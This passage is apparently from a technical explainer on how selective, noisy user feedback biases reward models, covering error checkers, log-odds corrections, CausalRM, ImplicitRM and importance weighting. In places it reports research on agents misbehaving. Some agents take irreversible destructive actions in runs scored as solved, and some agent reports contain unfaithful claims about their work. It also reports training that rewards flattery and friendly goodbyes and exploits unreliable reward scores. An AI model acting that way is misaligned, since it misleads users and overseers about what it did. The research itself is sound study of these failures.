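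Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. When asked to compare aquarium ticket prices, the agent guessed the child's price in six of twelve attempts, and only three of the six users noticed. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A product change like this could raise approval without improving any answer.

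### Auditors miss errors too

Auditors can miss errors too, because they are also people reading plausible answers. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors that drew no complaint. The estimates for the old and new models are then 920 and 1,032 errors, instead of 1,000 and 1,200. Both are too low, but the new model still looks worse. If the new model's answers are so polished that auditors catch only half of those errors, its estimate falls to 780, below the old model's 920, and the company again picks the wrong model. Wen and colleagues warn that developers' own spot checks can fail in this way.

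Companies can check code by running tests, and persuasive writing does not affect the results. But tests catch only the problems they were written to check for. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which labelled 2,620 agent runs step by step, found that in some runs scored as solved, the agent had taken irreversible, destructive actions. Tests can also reject good work. According to a forum post, *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, OpenAI audited part of a popular coding benchmark and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that the task description never mentioned.

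Experts with more time should catch more faults than users do. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects.

Language models can help with checking. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of its work, guided by a list of typical false claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. The researchers measured the checker's results against their own labels, so a false claim they had missed would not count as an error. The method also needs a record of the work, which an ordinary chat answer may not have.

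If the company knows how often a checker is wrong, it can correct for this. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the checker flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the checker flags e × s + (1 − e) × f of them. Solving for e gives

e = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models that grade answers. Among the new model's answers that drew no complaints, a checker with s = 87% and f = 3% would flag 10.3%. The formula then gives the true share of faulty answers as (10.3 − 3) / (87 − 3) = 8.7%.

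The formula works poorly for weak checkers because the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With s = 30% and f = 20%, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of ten percentage points in the estimate.

The company also has to estimate s and f from answers whose correctness it already knows. It could plant errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the checker finds. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes on its own, which would make the estimate of s too high and the estimated error rate too low. Values of s and f measured on the old model also may not hold for the new one, for the same reason that the old model's noticing rate did not.

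## When does selective feedback mislead a reward model, and do corrected ones do better?

A company can badly misjudge how satisfied its users are and still train a good reward model, because training mostly uses the scores to rank answers to the same prompt. In Han and colleagues' work on heart reactions, the assistant wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score. If the reward model had scored all four too low by the same large amount, the same answer would still have had the highest score. Selective feedback misleads this kind of training only when it favours some answers to a prompt over others.

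### How selection shifts a score

Suppose a company trains a reward model on thumbs, which record disapproval as well as approval. It scores each answer by the log-odds of approval, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for an approval rate p. Let x again be the prompt and a the answer, and let κ(x, a) be the response ratio among users who receive that answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds among responders = true odds × P(R=1 | Y=1, x, a) / P(R=1 | Y=0, x, a).

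The fraction is the response rate of satisfied users divided by that of dissatisfied ones, or 1/κ(x, a). Taking logarithms gives

log-odds among responders = true log-odds − log κ(x, a).

Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, use the same identity to shrink very large datasets. They note that the identity holds even when the strength of selection varies from case to case. The effect on the ranking therefore depends on what makes κ vary.

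### Selection that leaves the ranking intact

In pattern 2 of the running example, dissatisfied users respond three times as often as satisfied ones on both topics. The true log-odds of satisfaction are 1.39 for coding and 0 for advice, while the ratings give 0.29 and −1.10. Both scores are too low by log 3 (1.10), so the gap between them is still 1.39. If κ is 3 for every answer, the reward model greatly underestimates satisfaction but ranks the answers correctly.

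Case-control studies in medicine depend on this property. Suppose a disease affects 400 of 200,000 smokers and 400 of 800,000 non-smokers. A researcher recruits all 800 patients and 800 healthy people chosen at random, of whom about 160 smoke. Half the participants are ill, compared with 0.08% of the population, so the study cannot show how common the disease is. But the odds of illness are four times as high for smokers as for non-smokers in both the study and the population.

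Anderson discovered in 1972 that when participants are selected by outcome, researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression as if they had not been (recounted in Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000, *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling*). His proof covered only categorical explanatory variables. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic disease incidence models and case-control studies*, extended the result to variables of any kind. Researchers can estimate every term except the constant, which sets the overall level of risk.

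Meta used the same kind of selection on purpose, raising the share of hearts from 0.1% of messages to 10% of the training examples. That multiplies the odds of a heart by 111 and adds 4.7 to every log-odds score, so the ranking of answers doesn't change.

The ranking also survives if κ depends only on the prompt. Suppose that κ is 3 for coding and 1.5 for advice. Coding scores fall by 1.10 and advice scores by 0.41, so advice looks better relative to coding than it is. A company that used the scores to decide which topic needed work could make a mistake, but training does not compare an answer about code with an answer about a divorce. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to

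original probability × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A shift that depends only on the prompt multiplies this quantity by the same number for every answer to that prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Comparisons between answers can be correct even when the response rate depends on the answer. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) shows that odds ratios remain correct if the chance of a complete record is the product of two factors, one that doesn't depend on the outcome and one that doesn't depend on the exposure. In a chat product, long answers might push the rating buttons off the screen and halve the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users alike. The ratio κ would not change, so the company could still compare long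 answers with short ones. The opinions would be missing not at random, which would bias an estimate of satisfaction but not the ranking.

### Selection that reverses the ranking

Selective feedback starts to mislead a reward model when κ differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the earlier model randomly gives 2,000 of the 4,000 advice users a plain answer and the rest a warm one. The plain answers satisfy 55% of their readers and the warm ones 45%, so overall satisfaction with advice stays at 50%. Satisfied users respond at 2%, as in pattern 2.

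| Answer | κ | Truly satisfied | Approvals | Disapprovals | Share approving | Log-odds in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 55% | 22 | 54 | 29% | −0.90 |
| Warm, same κ | 3 | 45% | 18 | 66 | 21% | −1.30 |
| Warm, lower κ | 1.5 | 45% | 18 | 33 | 35% | −0.61 |

If the warm tone makes disappointed users half as likely to complain, the worse answer ranks higher. In general, the order reverses when the difference in log κ is greater than the true difference in log-odds. Here, those differences are 0.69 (log 2) and 0.40.

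Training then amplifies the mistake. In the formula above, an error of −log κ in an answer's score multiplies its probability by κ^(−1/β). If β = 0.2 and the original model gives plain and warm answers equally often, training on accurate scores would lead to plain answers 88% of the time, compared with only 19% for the scores from these ratings.

When Meta's training put too much weight on heart reactions, which users often gave as a goodbye, the assistant began to add closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A farewell makes a heart more likely even if the advice before it is no better. Similarly, users are more likely to copy a finished paragraph than an explanation of how to write their own, so counting copies as positive feedback favours the finished paragraph.

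The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases from the training data with a lightweight safety classifier, but this barely helped. Peng and colleagues had much more success on WildChat by correcting the labels of refusals. Meta relied on a separate safety score instead.

The ranking can also reverse when nobody's decision to respond depends on their opinion. Suppose that half the people who ask a medical question are doctors, of whom 4% respond, and half are patients, of whom 1% respond. An answer full of jargon satisfies 90% of doctors and 30% of patients, or 60% overall. A plain answer satisfies 60% of doctors and 80% of patients, or 70% overall. Because doctors supply four fifths of the ratings, the jargon gets 78% approval and the plain answer 64%. κ is 0.4 for the jargon and 1.3 for the plain answer, only because the two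 groups prefer different answers. Recording who is a doctor and giving that information to the reward model would solve the problem.

Thumbs also don't record how strongly people feel. If furious users respond more than mildly disappointed ones, an answer that infuriates a few people will have a higher κ than one that mildly disappoints the same number. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* (Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar problem in medical research, where the chance of a complete record depended on a continuous outcome that the analysis reduced to yes or no. The resulting bias in the odds ratio was generally small. Whether it is also small in chat feedback depends on how much more often people respond when they feel strongly.

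### What the scores and the model have to be like

The cancellation is a property of log-odds. According to the summary in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, selection on the outcome alone leaves the result of a logistic regression unbiased but generally biases a linear one. A company that fits a linear model to five-star ratings would therefore lose the protection it has when it fits a logistic model to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

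Using the probability of approval as the reward also distorts the size of improvements, even though it ranks single answers correctly. With κ = 3, a true improvement from 80% to 90% appears in the ratings as 57% to 75%, a gain of 18 points, while one from 45% to 55% appears as 21% to 29%, a gain of 7.5 points. A change in style that helped with coding and hurt with advice could therefore raise the average of these probabilities without raising the true average.

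The reward model also has to be flexible enough to fit the true pattern. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. They fit a logistic regression that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. In the full population, people with a family history dominate the result because they make up almost all the cases, and oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by four. In a sample selected only by outcome, with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the other group counts for more, and oatmeal appears to cut the odds by more than half.

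A reward model that could learn only one overall effect of warmth could make the same error if warmth helped with advice and hurt with code. Reward models built on large language models can represent such differences, but they may not learn them from a few thousand ratings. Bartlett and colleagues expect a slightly poor fit to cause only small biases, but they add that if the fit is very poor, the estimates are of doubtful use even with complete data.

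### What changes with a choice between two answers

When a user chooses between two answers on the same screen, the relevant comparison is between people who prefer one answer and people who prefer the other. The log-odds that a beats a′ among those who respond are

r(x, a) − r(x, a′) + log(response rate of people who prefer a / response rate of people who prefer a′).

Prompt difficulty and button size affect how often users respond, whichever answer they prefer, so these effects often cancel within each pair and the reward model does not have to learn them. If users who prefer the left-hand answer respond twice as often, showing the answers in random order also cancels that bias, because each answer appears on the left half the time.

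Feedback still misleads a reward model when users' preferences affect whether they give it. If 55% of users prefer the plain answer but those who prefer the warm one are twice as likely to click, only 38% of the recorded choices favour the plain answer. The reward model attributes the extra log 2 in the log-odds to warmth. It can fit the recorded choices perfectly, so its accuracy on such choices would not reveal the error.

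### CausalRM: correcting errors and reweighting answers

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines two corrections for feedback such as clicks, copies and upvotes. It modifies the loss to account for wrong labels, and it weights training examples using the probability that a user gives feedback on a particular answer.

A standard loss of the first type shows the idea. If users press the wrong thumb with probability ε, and ℓ(y) is the ordinary loss for label y, the corrected loss is

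((1 − ε) × ℓ(y) − ε × ℓ(1 − y)) / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the slips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the labels that users intended. The correction needs the right slip rate ε for each kind of answer. A uniform rate of 5% would be easy to handle, but users approve bad code far more often than that when they overlook a security hole.

The case for the weights is less clear. CausalRM argues that users mostly respond to answers they feel strongly about. If some answers draw more responses than others, but an answer's admirers and critics are equally likely to respond, then κ is 1 and the ratings already have the right log-odds. Weighting every rating of an answer by the same factor leaves those log-odds unchanged. The weights then help only if the reward model cannot fit all the answers well, because they give more influence to answers that the ratings underrepresent. If strong feelings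 instead make an answer's critics more likely to respond than its admirers, κ is not 1, and a single response probability for each answer cannot correct the difference. Weighting by topic failed on pattern 2 for the same reason.

Training an assistant with CausalRM produced gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, which test whether an assistant avoids giving harmful help. These figures combine the effects of both corrections, and they measure the assistant's safety rather than how well the reward model recovers users' opinions.

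### Learning from approval alone

Hearts and copies lack the protection that thumbs offer, because there are no disapprovals to fall when approvals fall. Let e(x, a) be the chance that a satisfied user acts. As *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows in a short proof, the recorded approval rate is a product:

P(heart | x, a) = e(x, a) × P(Y=1 | x, a).

The ranking stays the same if e is constant or depends only on the prompt. But if long answers hide the heart button and halve e, they get half as many hearts, and a good long answer can rank below a mediocre short one.

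If the company knew e, it could correct the hearts by dividing the predicted heart rate by e or by building e into the training. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes both. One method of the second kind counts each heart as 1/e satisfied users and 1 − 1/e dissatisfied ones, and each silent user as one dissatisfied user. In pattern 1, satisfied coding users leave a heart 1% of the time, so the 48 hearts count as 4,800 satisfied users and −4,752 dissatisfied ones. Adding the 5,952 silent users gives the correct total of 1,200 dissatisfied users. The negative count cancels out the 4,752 satisfied users who stayed silent and were therefore counted as dissatisfied.

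In practice nobody knows e. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to estimate it together with the preference. The method trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One predicts the chance y that a user likes an answer, and the other predicts the chance t that the user is disposed to act. A recorded copy means that both are true. When there is no copy, three explanations remain, with these probabilities:

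liked it but was not disposed to act: y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

disliked it but was disposed to act: (1 − y)t / (1 − yt)

disliked it and was not disposed to act: (1 − y)(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 50% and t is 20%, the three probabilities are 44%, 11% and 44%. The preference network then trains on the silent case as 44% liked and 56% disliked, whereas the usual approach counts it as entirely disliked. The other network trains on it as 11% disposed to act. The procedure then recalculates the probabilities with the updated networks and repeats.

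Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets in which people or GPT-4 had scored answers. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers scored for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has overall quality scores, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues labeled for the severity of any harm. They split each set of scores at its median into liked and disliked, then hid all the dislikes and some of the likes. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

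| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same, with inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| ImplicitRM, assuming no silent user is satisfied | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, with the chance of acting frozen | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

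Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator both did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. Weights change how much a label counts, but they cannot turn a false dislike into a like. ImplicitRM did much better than treating silence as dislike, but it beat the best alternative on each dataset, which also allowed for missing or wrong labels, by only 0.03 to 0.05. Another method, SelectMix, had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

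### Was there any selection to correct?

R² penalises predictions for being too low overall, even when they rank the answers correctly. Suppose half of all answers are liked, a reward model can tell exactly which ones, and users leave a heart on half of the liked answers. If the model were trained to treat a missing heart as a dislike, it would predict a 50% chance of a like for every liked answer and 0% for every disliked one. It would rank them perfectly but get an R² of only 0.5. If users left hearts on only a tenth of the liked answers, its R² would be −0.62. On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and the untreated model shrank from about 0.65 when a tenth of the likes were visible to 0.10 when nine tenths were. Predictions that were too low overall would produce that pattern.

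The way Wang and colleagues simulated feedback makes this more likely. According to their appendix, they set the chance that a user acts at 100% for a liked answer and 50% for a disliked one, then hid likes at random until the desired share remained visible. A dislike leaves no trace whether or not the user acts, so the 50% has no effect on the data. Every liked answer has the same chance of appearing as a like, so e is constant. As described, the simulation does not include answers that attract more copies than equally good ones, which is the problem that would reverse a ranking.

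R² dropped when the researchers froze the chance of acting at a constant. They take this as evidence that the chance varies between answers, but freezing it at the wrong constant would also lower R², even if the true chance were the same for every answer.

The experiments on downstream training are better evidence about ranking. They used an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so a general underestimate would cancel out. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the uncorrected reward model gave safe responses to 84% of HarmBench's harmful requests. The rate was 90% with SelectMix and 93% with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the corresponding figures were 77%, 84% and 88%. A smaller Qwen model also showed gains. The uncorrected reward model may have done worse because hiding likes at random gives equally good answers contradictory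 labels, which makes the ranking harder to learn from limited data.

These simulated users approved of harmless answers because the researchers used the severity labels as their preferences. Real users who ask for harmful help tend to dislike refusals, so an accurate estimate of their opinions could make the assistant less safe.

### One product, many possible splits

ImplicitRM also faces a problem that no amount of approval-only data can solve. The recorded rate is the product of two factors, and many different pairs of factors give the same rate. In pattern 1, 0.8% of coding answers receive a heart, and each of the following explanations fits that rate equally well.

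| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who act | Recorded hearts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (the truth) | 1% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% |

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) makes the same point about patient data. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged, and so does swapping the two models. This affects rankings too, because the split between the factors can differ from one answer to the next. If the warm answer receives twice as many hearts as the plain one, its readers may be twice as likely to be satisfied, or twice as likely to send a heart when they are.

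ImplicitRM's equations treat the two networks identically, so they don't determine which network learns preference and which learns the disposition to act. If both started with the same parameters, they would stay the same, and each would learn the square root of the recorded rate, as in the third row. Ranking by that square root gives the same order as ranking by raw hearts. In practice the starting parameters differ, and they may influence how the method splits the recorded rate between the two networks.

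Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Estimating those probabilities is the hard part, and the method would be largely unnecessary if we already knew how many silent users were satisfied.

Extra assumptions can separate how often an answer satisfies users from how often satisfied users leave a heart. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* offers one option, which is to assume that for every combination of factors that affects whether users respond, some answers are certain to please. If 1.2% of users give hearts to the best coding answers, and everyone liked those answers, then e, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a heart, is 1.2%. An answer with a heart rate of 0.8% would then have satisfied two thirds of its readers. This estimate would be wrong if the best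 answers got more hearts because they ended with a friendly goodbye, which made satisfied users more likely to respond.

Another option is to assume a mathematical form for both factors. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that if both follow logistic curves with different parameters, unlimited data determine those parameters. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) adds that the data still don't show which curve belongs to which factor. Like Heckman's model, which assumes bell curves, this approach depends on a shape that the data cannot confirm.

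A third approach assumes that the chance of someone giving feedback depends on fewer features than their opinion does. In search, one such feature is a result's position on the page, because people click only on results they notice, and noticing depends largely on position. If the same result appears in first and fifth place, the difference in clicks shows how much position matters. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) finds that relevance can be recovered, up to a common scale, only if enough results appear in multiple positions to connect all the positions. Some large real datasets may not meet this condition, and the remedies are to move results around or to treat similar positions as one.

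A chat company could do the same with the placement of its heart button, but that would correct only for the effect of placement. Warmth is part of the answer, and it can both improve the advice and make people more inclined to send a heart. Moving the button cannot separate these two effects.

The ImplicitRM experiments show that treating silence as dislike wastes information, and that a method that allows for satisfied but silent users can recover much of it. Results improved on all three datasets and, on PKU-SafeRLHF, also when the reward model was built on five other language models. A company could reasonably expect a similar benefit if satisfied users were about equally likely to act on every answer to a prompt. The experiments give little reason to expect the method to correct for flattery or friendly goodbyes.

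Real behaviour recorded alongside stated opinions would be a better test. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) combined workers' mouse and eye movements with their stated choices between answers. Adding the movements, especially those of the mouse, made reward models much better at predicting the choices. On the dataset's 695 pairs, a Claude model given no examples was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Because the researchers had both the behaviour and the opinions, they did not need to guess how to split a product into its factors. But the workers had agreed to state their preferences, so the study does not show how chat product users who give no feedback behave.

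## How do a model's earlier answers limit what its feedback can teach?

Even if every user rated every answer and noticed every fault, the ratings would cover only the earlier model's answers. But the company wants to know how people will judge a new model, which answers the same questions differently.

In the last section's example, half of 4,000 advice users received a plain answer and half a warm one. The plain answers satisfied 55% of their readers and the warm ones 45%. If a new model gives the plain answer 90% of the time, the company can predict that 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 45% = 54% of advice users will be satisfied, up from 50%. But the new model might also ask about the user's situation before giving advice, which the earlier model never did. The company cannot learn how users would react to that from ratings of the earlier model, however many it collects.

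### Importance weighting

Importance weighting extends this calculation to any pair of models. Let π_old(a|x) be the probability that the earlier model gives answer a to prompt x, and π_new(a|x) the probability that the new model does. Each rating of an old answer gets the weight

w = π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x).

In the example, a plain answer has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a warm one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average gives the new model's satisfaction rate because the old probabilities cancel:

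Σ π_old(a|x) × w × P(Y=1 | x, a) = Σ π_new(a|x) × P(Y=1 | x, a).

Both sums run over all possible answers. When only some users respond, the company also divides each weight by the probability that the user responds. The method assumes users would react to an answer the same way whichever model wrote it.

The probabilities cancel only if the earlier model had some chance of writing every answer that the new one might write. Suppose the new model gives a plain answer 60% of the time, a warm one 10% of the time, and a question 30% of the time, but the earlier model never asked questions. The weighted sum is then 0.6 × 55% + 0.1 × 45% = 37.5%, which counts everyone who is asked a question as dissatisfied. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 54%, which assumes that these users are as satisfied as the rest. The true figure could be anything from 37.5% to 67.5%. The gap can at least be detected,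 because the weights average 0.7 over the old answers when they should average 1.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so positivity formally holds. This helps little in practice, because if the earlier model would ask such a question once in a billion conversations, the logs will almost certainly contain no example.

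### Why long answers make the weights unstable

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio for each token. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. When users choose between two answers, the company has to multiply the two answers' weights, so two weights of 17,000 become about 300 million.

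A simple model shows how quickly this makes the ratings useless. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of s, and the logarithm of the total weight roughly follows a bell curve. For 200-token answers, the effective sample size is the number of ratings times e^(−200s²). With s = 0.05, 10,000 ratings are about as informative as 6,100 equally weighted ones. That number falls to 1,350 with s = 0.1 and to three with s = 0.2.

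Ackermann and colleagues' proof that weighting works has the same weakness, because the error it allows grows in proportion to the largest weight. Analysts therefore limit the weights. Clipping replaces any weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Relative weighting divides π_new by a mixture of the two models' probabilities. If the new model makes up 10% of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. The table shows how each method changes the weights of three 200-token answers.

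| Method | New model 5% more likely to choose each token | Equally likely | 5% less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 17,000 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| Relative weighting, 10% new model | 10 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| Flattening, power 0.005 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Flattening, power 0.001 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.99 |

All these methods introduce bias, usually by pulling the estimate back towards the earlier model. In the advice example, a power of 0.5 turns the weights 1.8 and 0.2 into 1.34 and 0.45. After rescaling, these are the correct weights for a model that gives the plain answer 75% of the time. The estimate is therefore 52.5% instead of 54%, and more ratings would not remove this error.

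Developers also clip ratios during reinforcement learning, but to keep each update small. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the training formulas compares the model during an update with the model just before it, and stops counting further gains from an answer once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. This clipping does not correct a reward model that learned from a different model's answers.

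### Reweighting the reward model

Importance weights, like the weights in CausalRM, help only if the reward model cannot fit all the answers well. Ordinary training makes such a model most accurate on the answers the earlier model wrote most often. As the assistant changes during training, it writes more and more answers that the reward model scores less accurately.

Ackermann and colleagues' method retrains the reward model along the way. They start with people's choices between pairs of answers from the original model, train a reward model on them, and use it to train the assistant on 100,000 answers. They then calculate how likely the changed assistant would be to write each of the original answers, and retrain the reward model on the same choices with a weighted loss. For a choice between a and a′, the weight is

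[π_new(a|x) × π_new(a′|x)] / [π_old(a|x) × π_old(a′|x)].

Then they continue training the assistant and can repeat the cycle. The method needs the original model's probability for every answer, but no new answers or judgements. A company whose logs mix several model versions would therefore have to record which version wrote each answer.

The researchers tested the method on summarising posts and on short chat requests. A reward model with eight billion parameters, rather than human judges, labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers and evaluated the trained assistants. The table shows how often this model preferred the assistant's answer to a reference answer.

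| Task and assistant | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With two retrained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. In another test, a small GPT model did the labelling and judging, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

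The whole procedure clearly helps, but the weights may contribute little. At each stage, the researchers also measured the penalty for drift from the latest assistant instead of the original one. In a single run on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting.

The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, so two pairs whose full weights differed by a factor of 17,000 ended up with weights 1% apart. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. That spread is as large as the four points that remain for the retrained reward models. A comparison with a reward model retrained on equal weights would show whether the weights matter. The best evidence for the principle comes from a toy problem in which each answer was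 a point on a plane. With the full weights, the assistant came close to the best possible result, while ordinary training stalled.

### Combining weights with predictions

The doubly robust estimator, which uses weighted ratings to correct predicted opinions, also works with importance weights. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, introduced this approach to language model training as doubly robust causal preference optimisation. Their estimate of how well a new model would do is

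average of m(x, a) over the new model's answers + average of w × (Y − m(x, a)) over the old ones,

where m is the predicted rating. If a company predicts 50% satisfaction for every advice answer, the first term is 50%. Plain answers did five points better than predicted and warm ones five points worse, so the second term adds 0.5 × 1.8 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 4 points. The result is 54%, which is correct even though the predictions were wrong.

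The correction works only for kinds of answers that appear in the old data. Suppose the old model never replied with a question, but the new one does so 30% of the time. If the company predicts that 70% of users will like these replies, that prediction adds 21 percentage points to the new model's estimated approval rate, and the old ratings can't be used to check it.

Lin and colleagues trained a Llama model to write less hateful or more persuasive text, using two datasets whose organisers had assigned texts to readers at random. In one, readers judged whether social media comments were hateful. In the other, they read passages about the 2019–20 Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 judged the results on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On the social media comments, combining weights with predictions worked better than using predictions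 alone. On the Hong Kong texts, weights alone did best, probably because readers' responses were so hard to predict that the predictions mostly added noise.

The researchers then reversed all the Hong Kong ratings in the prediction model's training data, so that the model favoured the least persuasive passages. The method that relied on predictions alone got significantly worse, but the combined method did not, because it could correct the predictions with the original ratings. This protection depends on random assignment, which ordinary chat logs lack because users choose what to ask.

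The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the probability of each text is known or correctly estimated. In the experiments, the researchers estimated them with another language model because this worked better. The judgements are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human judges of the Hong Kong texts scored only 0.17 with each other and about 0.2 with GPT-4.

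### How well must the old answers cover the new ones?

Reward models for ByteDance's assistant Cici lost accuracy when the answers changed. Cici offers users three follow-up questions they might want to ask. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 950,000 pairs of these suggestions, one that a user had clicked and one that the same user had ignored. On pairs collected four weeks later, a standard reward model picked the clicked suggestion 67.5% of the time, about as often as on pairs from the training period. When the suggestions came from a newer model, its accuracy fell to 58.6%, roughly halving its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model four times as large fell from 68.3% to 60.1%.

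The newer model had learned from suggestions that a reward model scored highly, so its suggestions may have been closer in quality and harder to tell apart, which could also explain some of the drop.

Yin and colleagues therefore also penalised suggestions that the original model would have been unlikely to write. With this penalty, their final system produced 80 more useful suggestions than the baseline across 100 test conversations, compared with 40 more without it. The system without the penalty also sometimes wrote badly formatted text that scored well.

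Nie and colleagues had a similar failure with the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot. On conversations from the public, their reward model scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long trial with real users, the new version barely changed how many people engaged, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. The researchers concluded that training had led the chatbot to give kinds of answers that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

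Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how much more data is needed when coverage is poor. They describe each answer by a list of features. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, for any feature or combination of features, of the variance in the ideal model's answers to the variance in the old model's answers. If the variance in tone were ten times as high in the ideal model's answers as in the old model's, C would be at least 10.

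In the worst case, a company that can use only the old model's answers needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to reduce the error to ε. A company that collects comparisons on the latest model's answers after each update needs a number proportional to C × log(1/ε). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons of old answers, but only a few more rounds with fresh ones. Fresh answers help because each update brings the model closer to the ideal, so its next answers contain more of the features that matter. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of the features and that the recorded choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula without selection bias.

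Old comparisons remain useful when new ones are available. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of training in which a large reward model stood in for human judges. Reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds did best, although they also had more data. When the amount of data was held constant, a mixture of old and new comparisons did slightly better than the newest ones alone. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that a mixture worked best.

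New answers may not help if people don't judge them. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that sampled new answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated answers from the largest group as better than the others. On summaries with the smallest assistant, it reached 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. None of these experiments compares fresh human judgements with reweighted old ones, so they do not show how much a company would lose by choosing reweighting, the cheaper option.

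### Items at the top get more clicks

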